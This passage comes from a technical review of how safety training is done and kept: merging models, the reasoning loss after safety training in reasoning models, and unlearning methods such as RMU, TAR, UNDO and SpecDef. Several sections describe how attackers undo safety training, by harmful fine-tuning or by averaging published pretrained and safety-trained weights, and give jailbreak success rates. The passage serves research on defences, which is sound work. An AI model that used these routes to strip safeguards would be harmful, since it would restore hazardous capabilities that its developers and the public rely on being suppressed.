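A developer can also train several models for different purposes and average their weights. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this with training one model on all the data, which requires choosing the proportions of each kind of data in advance. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups, according to whether the datasets taught helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination, then trained one model on each group and merged the five models.

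The summary score is the average percentage gain in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best data mix scored 10.2 percent and a plain average of the weights scored 7.4 percent. For Mistral-7B, they scored 1.5 percent and almost zero. The paper's own merging method, RESM, did better than both, with 15.0 percent for Llama and 3.4 percent for Mistral. RESM breaks each model's weight changes into separate directions, keeps the most important ones and adjusts them so that the models interfere less with each other.

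The individual scores for Llama show where the gains came from (higher is better throughout):

| Version | SALAD-Bench (safety) | OR-Bench (avoiding over-refusal) | HaluEval-Wild (honesty) | MMLU | HumanEval-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 | 68.2 | 53.1 |
| Best data mix | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 57.3 |
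| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 68.4 | 56.6 |

RESM's advantage comes mainly from refusing fewer harmless requests, which Yang and colleagues count as part of harmlessness. On SALAD-Bench, the merged model was slightly less safe than the original. The best data mix had the highest average on the eight helpfulness tests, most of which measure knowledge, maths or coding. So this comparison supports merging models to reduce over-refusal, but gives little reason to expect merging to preserve more capability than a good mix of data.

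### Protecting the directions that matter for safety

Plain averaging treats a weight that matters for refusals like any other. AlignMerge, which Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, treats some directions in the weights as more important for safety than others. It combines a chat model $\theta_{\mathrm{IT}}$, a safety-trained model and one or more models with special skills. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between model $k$ and the chat model, the method looks for the combined change $\delta$ that minimises

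$$\sum_k\lambda_k\|\delta-\Delta_k\|_G^2+\lambda_{\mathrm{align}}\|P_A\delta\|_{F_A}^2+\lambda_{\mathrm{bud}}\big[\max\{0,\,A_{\min}-A(\theta_{\mathrm{IT}}+\delta)\}\big]^2$$

The first term keeps the result close to all the models. It measures distance with the Fisher information $G$, which counts changes more heavily when they strongly affect the model's outputs. The second penalises movement in the directions that most affect answers to safety prompts. The third applies if an alignment score $A$ falls below a chosen minimum. That score measures how cleanly the model's hidden states separate safe from unsafe material.

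For Llama-3 8B, the results were:

| Model | Toxicity rate (%) | Instruction following | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| Better of the two skilled models | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

The plain average was almost as toxic as the skilled models, even though it included a safety-trained model. AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained model on toxicity and lost only about one point of capability compared with the better skilled model. On average, four other model families showed the same pattern.

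These results are hard to explain from the objective. The second term keeps the merged model close to the chat model, which had a toxicity rate of 18.4 percent. The third term sets a minimum alignment score no higher than the chat model's own, so a merged model can meet it without being safer than the chat model. Only the first term pulls the merged model towards the safety-trained model, and it also pulls it towards the skilled models. Yet toxicity rose to about 14 percent when Roy and colleagues removed either the second or the third term. An independent replication would be valuable.

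### Whether a deep change would survive averaging

The main results in these studies don't test relearning resistance. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticises earlier work on safety-aware merging for using fixed tests on narrow sets of models, since a defence can look much stronger on a fixed test than against an attacker who adapts to it.

A more basic problem is that Gemma's post-training barely changed its hazardous knowledge. Hu and colleagues report WMDP scores of 56.2 percent before and 56.4 percent after, so averaging had no deep change to preserve or destroy. AlignMerge did preserve a change inside the model. Its alignment score was 0.77, close to the safety-trained model's 0.78, while the plain average scored 0.59. But AlignMerge's objective includes that score. And as Zhu and colleagues' probes showed, a model's hidden states can separate harmful requests from harmless ones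 almost perfectly while the model still answers the harmful ones.

Averaging probably makes safety training easier to undo because, as with gradient projection, an attacker has a smaller change to reverse. If a developer publishes both the pretrained and the safety-trained weights, an attacker may not need to train at all, since anyone can average the two. The ToxiGen results suggest that a small share of the pretrained weights could be enough to undo the safety training.

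A deeper change might resist this kind of attack, but averaging might then fail to recover capability for the same reason. Song and Zheng describe earlier work in which models that depended on different internal mechanisms could not be joined by a straight path of low loss. If deep safety training changed a model's mechanisms that much, the models in between might be bad at everything. Extrapolating beyond the chat model isn't a way to get depth. When Hu and colleagues doubled the change that post-training had made ($\alpha=2$), the score on IFEval fell to 10.3 percent and the score on the hardest maths problems to 0.6 percent.

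Researchers could test this with little compute by averaging the weights of a model that has lost its hazardous knowledge with those of the original, raising the original's share by a tenth at a time. If WMDP scores rose long before MMLU scores recovered, averaging would be a poor way to regain capability lost to safety training and a good way for an attacker to restore hazardous knowledge. If both scores stayed low until the weights were close to the original's, averaging would serve neither purpose.

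## Reasoning models and the disputed loss of reasoning ability

Safety training has halved one reasoning model's average score on maths and science tests but barely changed other models' scores. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers, and much of its skill at hard problems depends on it. In most experiments, researchers have added safety training after the reasoning training. The safety examples often contain a brief refusal with little reasoning before it, so the model may learn to reason less on every kind of problem.

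### A short refusal and a large loss

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces (DeepSeek-32B for short). All three started as the same Qwen chat model. The researchers then fine-tuned all of each model's weights on five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every trace consists of the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal follows. SafeChain has long traces, generated by a DeepSeek model, that consider why someone might ask the question and what harm an answer could do. The results for s1.1-32B were:

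| Model | Harmful answers (%) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

Reasoning training had made the model far more willing to answer harmful questions. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model 8 points worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the model's average reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of harmful questions.

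LIMO-32B is an exception to this apparent trade of reasoning for safety. Training on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. The model became no safer, so something other than safety must have caused its loss of reasoning ability.

DeepSeek-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, compared with 15 points after training on DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage because its reasoning traces came from a related model and resembled what DeepSeek-32B would have written. The loss may also have been small because SafeChain changed the model's behavior only slightly, as harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

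### Safer models that kept their reasoning

Two months later, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, reported much smaller losses. They trained four models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones, and varied the reasoning traces in the safety examples.

Training on traces taken directly from DeepSeek-R1 didn't make the models much safer, even after a filter had removed the unsafe traces. In many of the remaining traces, DeepSeek-R1 refused a request, such as one to explain how to build a bomb, but then reasoned about whether to play the character the prompt had asked for. In a test with 250 examples, removing traces with other flaws didn't help, but also removing these hesitant traces lowered the attack success rate from 45 to 21 percent.

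They then told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse firmly and not look for ways to partly comply. They also tried short traces and traces that went through a checklist of harms, both written by GPT-4o, as well as refusals with an empty trace. In the table, the first number is the average score on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and a coding test, and the second is the average attack success rate (%).

| Traces in the safety data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
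|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 / 63.3 | 47.2 / 60.0 | 80.0 / 60.0 | 73.5 / 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, default | 58.8 / 38.0 | 45.1 / 36.0 | 79.1 / 58.0 | 73.0 / 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, firm | 58.9 / 6.7 | 41.9 / 6.0 | 76.6 / 6.7 | 73.4 / 3.3 |
| Short | 59.7 / 7.3 | 42.8 / 6.0 | 77.0 / 12.7 | 75.3 / 1.3 |
| Checklist | 57.4 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 7.3 | 79.0 / 2.7 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| Empty | 58.4 / 63.3 | 44.3 / 34.7 | 66.8 / 1.3 | 54.4 / 26.7 |

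Firm, short and checklist traces all made the models much safer. Two models kept their reasoning scores, while the Llama model lost up to 5.3 points and Qwen3-14B up to 3.4. Zhang and colleagues call reasoning "largely unaffected", which slightly understates the Llama model's losses.

Empty traces greatly lowered the two larger models' scores, but only on some tests. Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 63.9 to 25.9, while its AIME score stayed at 80.8. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better at coding, but its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2 to 52.2. A model that could no longer reason would presumably get worse at all three, so it seems more likely that these models had learned to skip the trace on certain kinds of question.

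Further experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model varied the amount of data. Its reasoning scores stayed stable with anything from 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The 100 harmless examples mattered a good deal for over-refusal. Without them, the model refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with at most 12 percent with them. Adding them raised the attack success rate from between 1.3 and 2.0 percent to between 4.0 and 7.3 percent. (The harmless examples and the test prompts both came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so over-refusal may have fallen less on other kinds of request.)

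### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested the same DeepSeek-32B model, and both found that it lost little reasoning ability when the safety data contained real reasoning traces and a lot when the traces were nearly or completely empty. Short traces aren't necessarily a problem, since GPT-4o's were about a quarter as long as DeepSeek-R1's default ones and worked well. But each of those traces discussed the particular request, whereas DirectRefusal uses the same one-sentence trace in all 1,000 examples.

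The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, probably explains much of the remaining difference. Huang and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$, ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues recommend. When Zhang and colleagues tried higher rates on their 7-billion-parameter model, its reasoning got markedly worse and it also became less safe.

The missing harmless examples are a less likely cause. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores stayed close to the original with or without them, although they might matter more at a higher learning rate. The choice of tests also contributes. Both studies used AIME and MATH-500, but only Huang and colleagues used GPQA, and it was the only reasoning test they reported for LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-32B.

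### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

If unfamiliar safety data causes the loss, making the data more familiar should reduce it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having a model rewrite its own safety examples before training. The method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), works as follows:

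1. Show the model each trace and each answer from an existing safety dataset, and ask it to express them in its own words.
2. Reject any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or talks about the task of rewriting, and use the original text instead.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The researchers kept the high learning rate from *Safety Tax* and trained s1.1 models on three datasets, including STAR-1, whose long traces refer to safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose traces assess whether a request is harmful. The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests and three safety tests (higher is better).

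| Model and dataset | Reasoning: original model | After plain data | After rewritten data | Safety: original model | After plain data | After rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 38.3 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 27.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

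Rewriting recovered 77 percent of the lost reasoning score for DirectRefusal in the smaller model, 58 percent for R1-ACT and only 20 percent for STAR-1. In the larger model it recovered 61 percent. The models stayed almost as safe overall, though the larger one's safety score on WildJailbreak fell from 91.6 with plain data to 82.0 with rewritten data.

Familiar wording may not fully explain why rewriting helps. In one example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is not much closer to a long chain of thought. Rewriting also replaces one repeated sentence with many different ones, and this variety may be what helps. In an example from STAR-1, the original trace begins "Okay, so the user is asking", much like the s1.1 models' own traces, while the rewritten version is a terse summary. A model asked to rephrase a trace evidently doesn't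 write the way it does when it reasons, which may be why rewriting STAR-1 helped so little.

Xie and colleagues also measured how closely the trained models' answers to maths problems resembled the original model's. Models whose answers were less similar were also less accurate, but this correlation can't show which caused which, because a model that gets worse at maths will also write different answers. An experiment with 600 DirectRefusal examples provides better evidence. Accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent as the researchers increased the share of rewritten examples from zero to 100 percent.

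Some of the measured changes in reasoning scores may reflect the length of the traces rather than the quality of the reasoning. The tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, while Zhang and colleagues allowed about 30,000. The original s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size, probably because it often ran out of tokens.

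Data that the model writes from scratch should be even more familiar to it. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steered a model towards refusal and trained it on the traces it produced. A very small Qwen model trained this way became safer than one trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned about equally well. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on such data can still reduce reasoning ability, because the model learns from finished answers instead of getting corrections on what it currently writes. The supporting measurement shows that the model hadn't fully learned the safe behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model had lost reasoning ability.

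Restricting the weight update may also help. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) attributes the loss to full fine-tuning, which changes the weights in many unnecessary directions. When Xie and colleagues combined rewritten DirectRefusal data with low-rank training, s1.1-7B's safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7 and its reasoning score from 57.8 to 59.2. Low-rank training on the plain data left all three safety scores unchanged, so that run may have had a fault, and the two runs can't be compared fairly.

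### Newer models and automated training

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models with a system that searches for training recipes automatically. In each round, the system attacks the current model, tries several ways of training on the successful attacks, and runs the most promising ones at full scale. If a model follows instructions less well, the system can add general examples or train more gently. It keeps the version with the largest safety gain, as long as instruction following and the share of harmless requests answered have each fallen by no more than 3 points. All the training uses low-rank updates.

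The table shows scores before and after. X-Teaming is an attack over several turns of conversation that the researchers didn't use in training.

| Model | X-Teaming attack success (%) | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 → 17.0 | 83.8 → 86.9 | 85.7 → 84.9 | 94.5 → 93.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 100.0 → 27.7 | 71.2 → 66.2 | 73.4 → 70.1 | 86.5 → 84.8 |
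| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 → 37.7 | 87.4 → 88.4 | 87.2 → 86.3 | 95.8 → 93.7 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 72.2 → 73.7 | 77.1 → 79.4 | 90.1 → 88.3 |

Three of the four models roughly maintained or improved their GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores. Each score comes from a single run, and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so Qwen's 3-point gain is six questions and could easily be noise. Ministral's 5-point loss is ten questions, but it is probably real, because its MMLU-Pro score also fell and two competing safety methods lowered both scores too.

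Ministral also changed the most in safety training. It answered 85 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak requests before training and 2.6 percent after, while none of the other models started above 36 percent. A larger correction may do more damage, but four models are too few to establish that. IFEval scores fell slightly for all four. The system had checked candidates on some of the IFEval prompts, so the true decline could be somewhat larger.

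When training includes general or reasoning data, gains from that data can hide a loss from the safety data. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning data together, using a form of gradient projection, and report no loss of reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But they define this loss by comparing the trained model with the original, not with a model trained on the reasoning data alone.

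### How much of the loss comes from safety itself

Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as the capability that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice". The evidence doesn't support "inevitably" for training that teaches a model to refuse. Rewriting the data recovered between a fifth and three quarters of the lost reasoning score, so mismatched or repetitive data caused a good part of the loss. The remaining loss of 8 to 16 points may also be avoidable, because those models were still trained at the high learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used a lower learning rate and better traces, and their models became about as safe and lost between zero and 5 points. Most of the 31-point loss in *Safety Tax* therefore probably came from how the researchers trained the model.

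Even the last few points may not come from safety. Researchers could test this by training a model on 1,000 harmless questions with an equally short, fixed trace such as "I can answer this quickly!" If that model lost as much reasoning ability as the DirectRefusal model, the content of the safety data would not be the cause.

This low estimate applies to learning to refuse, which seems to require very little change. Xie and colleagues found that training on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised s1.1-7B's safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, although the model then refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If so few examples can teach a model to refuse, a similar number might undo that training. The experiments with s1.1, the DeepSeek models and ReSI didn't test whether the models would resist relearning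 unsafe behavior, so a more lasting change might reduce reasoning ability more.

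## Removing knowledge after pretraining while protecting the rest

Several methods can suppress hazardous knowledge in a finished model while lowering its general test scores by only a point or two. Researchers call this unlearning, whether or not the knowledge is gone. But anyone who can fine-tune the model can bring the knowledge back, often within a few dozen updates. Methods that resist fine-tuning for longer have mostly either reduced general knowledge much more or required much more computation.

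### Disrupting one set of text and protecting another

Most unlearning methods use a training objective with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;D_r)$$

The forget term shrinks as training disrupts the model's hidden states or predictions on the forget set $D_f$, and $\lambda$ weights the retain loss on the retain set $D_r$.

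Suppose a model uses a single internal number $z$, currently 10, for both hazardous and harmless biology. If the forget term is $z^2$ and the retain loss is $(z-10)^2$, the total is smallest at

$$z=\frac{10\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, $z$ falls to 0.9 and the model loses both kinds of biology. With $\lambda=9$, $z$ only falls to 9 and the model keeps both. No $\lambda$ removes the hazardous kind and keeps the harmless kind, because both depend on $z$. If harmless biology depended on a different number, training could erase hazardous biology at any $\lambda$ without damaging the harmless kind.

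Real knowledge presumably lies somewhere in between. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model that could also add and subtract. They used MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every next token the same probability on the forget set. At the gentlest setting, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.8 to 12.8 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 87.5 to 86.0 percent. A harsher setting reduced multiplication and division to 1.3 percent but also reduced addition and subtraction to 79.5 percent. At the harshest settings, the model could hardly do any arithmetic.

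Removing Korean from a model that knew Korean and English did much less damage. The prediction error on English text rose only from 4.94 to 4.99, while the error on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38. Two languages may share fewer parts of a model than two kinds of arithmetic do.

The choice of text matters as well as the weighting. When Lee and colleagues used public datasets to remove weapons-related biology, several methods did well on the training objective but didn't lower WMDP scores much. They suspect the models had learned to tell the forget and retain sets apart by superficial differences. To prevent this, they had another model turn both sets into questions and answers, so that the sets differed mainly in subject.

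### Three methods from 2024

The researchers who created WMDP also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). At a few chosen layers, it pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a random direction $u$, and holds the hidden states for other text close to their original values $h_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

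Here $c$ sets how far the states should move along the random direction. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the text is about a topic such as making a virus more dangerous. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) found that RMU lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5 to 31.2 percent. The model's MMLU score fell only from 67.3 to 65.8 percent, but this score excludes subjects related to biosecurity, so it can't show whether the model lost knowledge in them.

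Circuit breakers apply a similar idea to harmful requests in general. Training turns the hidden states for harmful inputs until they are at right angles to the original ones, which should stop the model from continuing a harmful answer. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests on the same Llama model, circuit breakers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 14.7 to 1.4 percent, while the model's conversation score fell only from 8.1 to 8.0 out of 10. But after fine-tuning on harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the original model, which had only ordinary refusal training, after the same fine-tuning. The large change to the hidden states therefore didn't make the safety training more durable.

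Tamper-resistant safeguards, or TAR, train the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues begin by scrambling the model's hidden states on hazardous text. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on such text for up to 64 updates, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy's predictions close to random. They repeat this 750 times. Throughout, the retain loss is

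$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta,x)+\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\mathrm{start}}(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary error in predicting the next token and $h_{\mathrm{start}}$ gives the hidden states from before the simulated attacks began. The loss penalises worse predictions on harmless text and also any movement of the hidden states behind them. For biosecurity, the researchers then tested the finished model with 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 updates each:

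| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU without related subjects (%) | WMDP biology before attack (%) | WMDP biology after attack, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| MaxEnt | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| LLMU (an earlier unlearning method) | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Scrambling only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR, lower weight on resistance | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
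| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than the older methods, but the model trained with it scored 54.7 on MMLU, compared with 67.3 for the undefended model. That is a loss of 12.6 points in subjects supposedly unrelated to biological weapons. The loss was 11.7 points when the researchers removed knowledge of chemical weapons and 7.5 points when they removed knowledge of cyberattacks.

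The lower-weight version of TAR, which counted resistance to attack a quarter as much relative to the retain loss, kept much of the resistance and lost less general capability. Its MMLU score fell 4.8 points to 62.5, and its WMDP score after an attack was 39.9 percent. Quadrupling the weight lowered that WMDP score by another 4.7 points but took 7.8 more points off MMLU. Scrambling alone had already lowered MMLU to 59.7, below the lower-weight model's final score, so later training can apparently repair some of the damage. A better starting point might reduce the loss further.

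TAR also works partly because attacks damage the model's general capability. When an attack failed to restore the hazardous knowledge, the model usually did badly on the rest of MMLU too. A damaged model is useless to an attacker, but a customer whose fine-tuning data happened to include hazardous biology could cause the same damage by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data still works. After training on economics texts, the model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent.

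TAR was a poor tradeoff for refusals. The conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3, and before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4 percent of the time, about twice as often as against the original model. After harmful fine-tuning, they succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, only moderately below the original's 72.5 percent.

### How long the protection lasts

An outside team found two problems with the first release of TAR. First, certain prompts could still bring out the hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to the retain set, which contained much material that belonged in the forget set, so the retain loss had preserved knowledge they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models, and the problem disappeared. Second, resistance to 1,000 updates depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. A bug had hidden this by reusing the same orders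 in training and testing. After the researchers fixed it, the models still consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 updates.

Later results were worse. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned protected models until they scored 60 percent on WMDP biology. At the setting that worked fastest, this took:

| Model | Updates to reach 60 percent |
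|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 10 |
| RMU | 23 |
| Circuit breakers | 23 |
| TAR | 66 |
| A different model, pretrained on filtered data | 126 |

TAR lasted nearly three times as long as RMU, but far short of 500 updates. The two teams' attacks differed in several ways, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. The 60 percent target is also higher than the undefended model's starting score of 48.2, so some of the updates taught the models new material or familiarised them with the test. Even allowing for that, RMU delayed the attacker by only 13 updates.

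Averaging the TAR results over 26 attacks also hides the ones that succeeded. Lee and colleagues point out that a few attacks fully restored the hazardous knowledge, and a real attacker needs only one that works.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from independent testing is several hundred updates. Models treated with longer-lasting methods tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency. The researchers add that even an attack of thousands of updates might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although getting suitable training data could be harder.

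### Suppress, damage, repair

In June 2025, Lee and colleagues showed why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights had evidently kept something useful about the language that didn't show in its outputs.

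A new model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This kind of training, called distillation, transfers the original model's behavior but seems not to transfer knowledge that doesn't appear in its predictions.

Distilling into a completely new model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

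1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method such as MaxEnt or RMU.
2. Damage a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's predictions on general text. Stop when it has regained 95 percent of that model's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

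The damage in the middle step is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is noise of the kind that developers use to set a new network's starting weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0$, nothing changes. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, the copy is a new random network. In between, at $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.02 and then receives noise at 6 percent of the usual scale. The choice of $\beta$ turned out to matter much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without any noise also worked.

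To measure robustness, the researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the removed skill and took the attacker's best result, $P$. They then placed UNDO on a scale between the suppressed model and a model pretrained without the relevant data:

$$R=\frac{P_{\mathrm{UNDO}}-P_{\mathrm{suppressed}}}{P_{\mathrm{filtered}}-P_{\mathrm{suppressed}}},\qquad C=\frac{S_{\mathrm{UNDO}}}{S_{\mathrm{filtered}}}$$

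$C$ is the computation needed, and $S$ is the number of training steps. For example, suppose an attack brings multiplication accuracy back to 80 percent in the suppressed model, 20 percent in the filtered model and 35 percent in the UNDO model. Then $R$ is 0.75, so UNDO has closed three quarters of the gap between the suppressed and filtered models.

More damage made the models more robust but slower to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in a straight line with computation. For multiplication and division, it rose more steeply at first, though damage below about $\alpha=0.55$ made little difference. At $\alpha=0.6$, the repair took about 35 percent as much data as pretraining for the language model and 20 percent for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also required labels for only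 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

UNDO therefore replaces much of the capability loss with extra computation. The damage weakens everything the model can do, and the developer then trains the model to restore its harmless abilities. For some developers, the extra computation may be small, because many already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run and could suppress the hazardous knowledge first.

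Some capability stays lost even with plenty of computation, because the repaired model learns from the suppressed one and inherits its weaknesses. Suppression had already lowered the addition and subtraction score from 87.5 to 79.5 percent. A repaired model whose training stopped at 95 percent of that lower score would reach about 75.5 percent, 12 points below the original model.

With too little computation, the loss can be much larger. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, limited computation restricted Lee and colleagues to mild damage, with $\alpha=0.25$. UNDO made weapons-related knowledge harder to relearn than suppression alone did, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.9 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The model didn't recover from greater damage. Its MMLU score fell from 55 percent in the original to 37 percent at $\alpha=0.35$ and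 to 25 percent, the level of guessing, at $\alpha=0.6$.

The researchers blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent as many as Gemma's pretraining. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at this scale. If the proportions from the small models held, a repair at $\alpha=0.6$ would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as they used.

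### Slowing the attacker without removing anything

Rosati and colleagues tried to make fine-tuning itself fail. A standard result for gradient descent relates the number of updates $k$ to how sharply the loss curves:

$$k\ge\frac{\big(L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $L$ is a bound on the curvature, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ are the weights at the start and end of the attacker's training, and $\epsilon$ is how close to the end the attacker needs to get. Useful fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and earlier attempts to lengthen that distance had failed. The researchers therefore raised the curvature, an approach they call convergence-rate control.

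A developer could replace a layer that multiplies its input by 2 with two layers, one that multiplies by 0.001 and one that multiplies by 2,000, without changing the output for any input. But for an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature with respect to the small weight is $2{,}000^2$, or 4 million, compared with 1 for the original weight. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest safe step falls from 2 to 0.0000005. Larger steps wreck the model, and steps this small can have no effect in a real network.

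Their algorithm, SpecDef, does this to a few of a model's weight matrices. It multiplies their largest singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch its input, and adds a layer that cancels the effect. Applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of one billion, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on MMLU and three other general tests changed by at most 1 point. When the researchers combined SpecDef, at a multiplier of 10,000, with an unlearning method, fine-tuning ruined the model's fluency within about ten updates at every setting in the main comparison.

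SpecDef does not change the model's knowledge, so the researchers had to apply it to a model that had already gone through unlearning. By the measures used for other methods, it appears to be very durable, with almost no safety tax. Its main drawback for customers is that it slows every kind of fine-tuning, including harmless kinds. A hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records would have the same trouble as an attacker.

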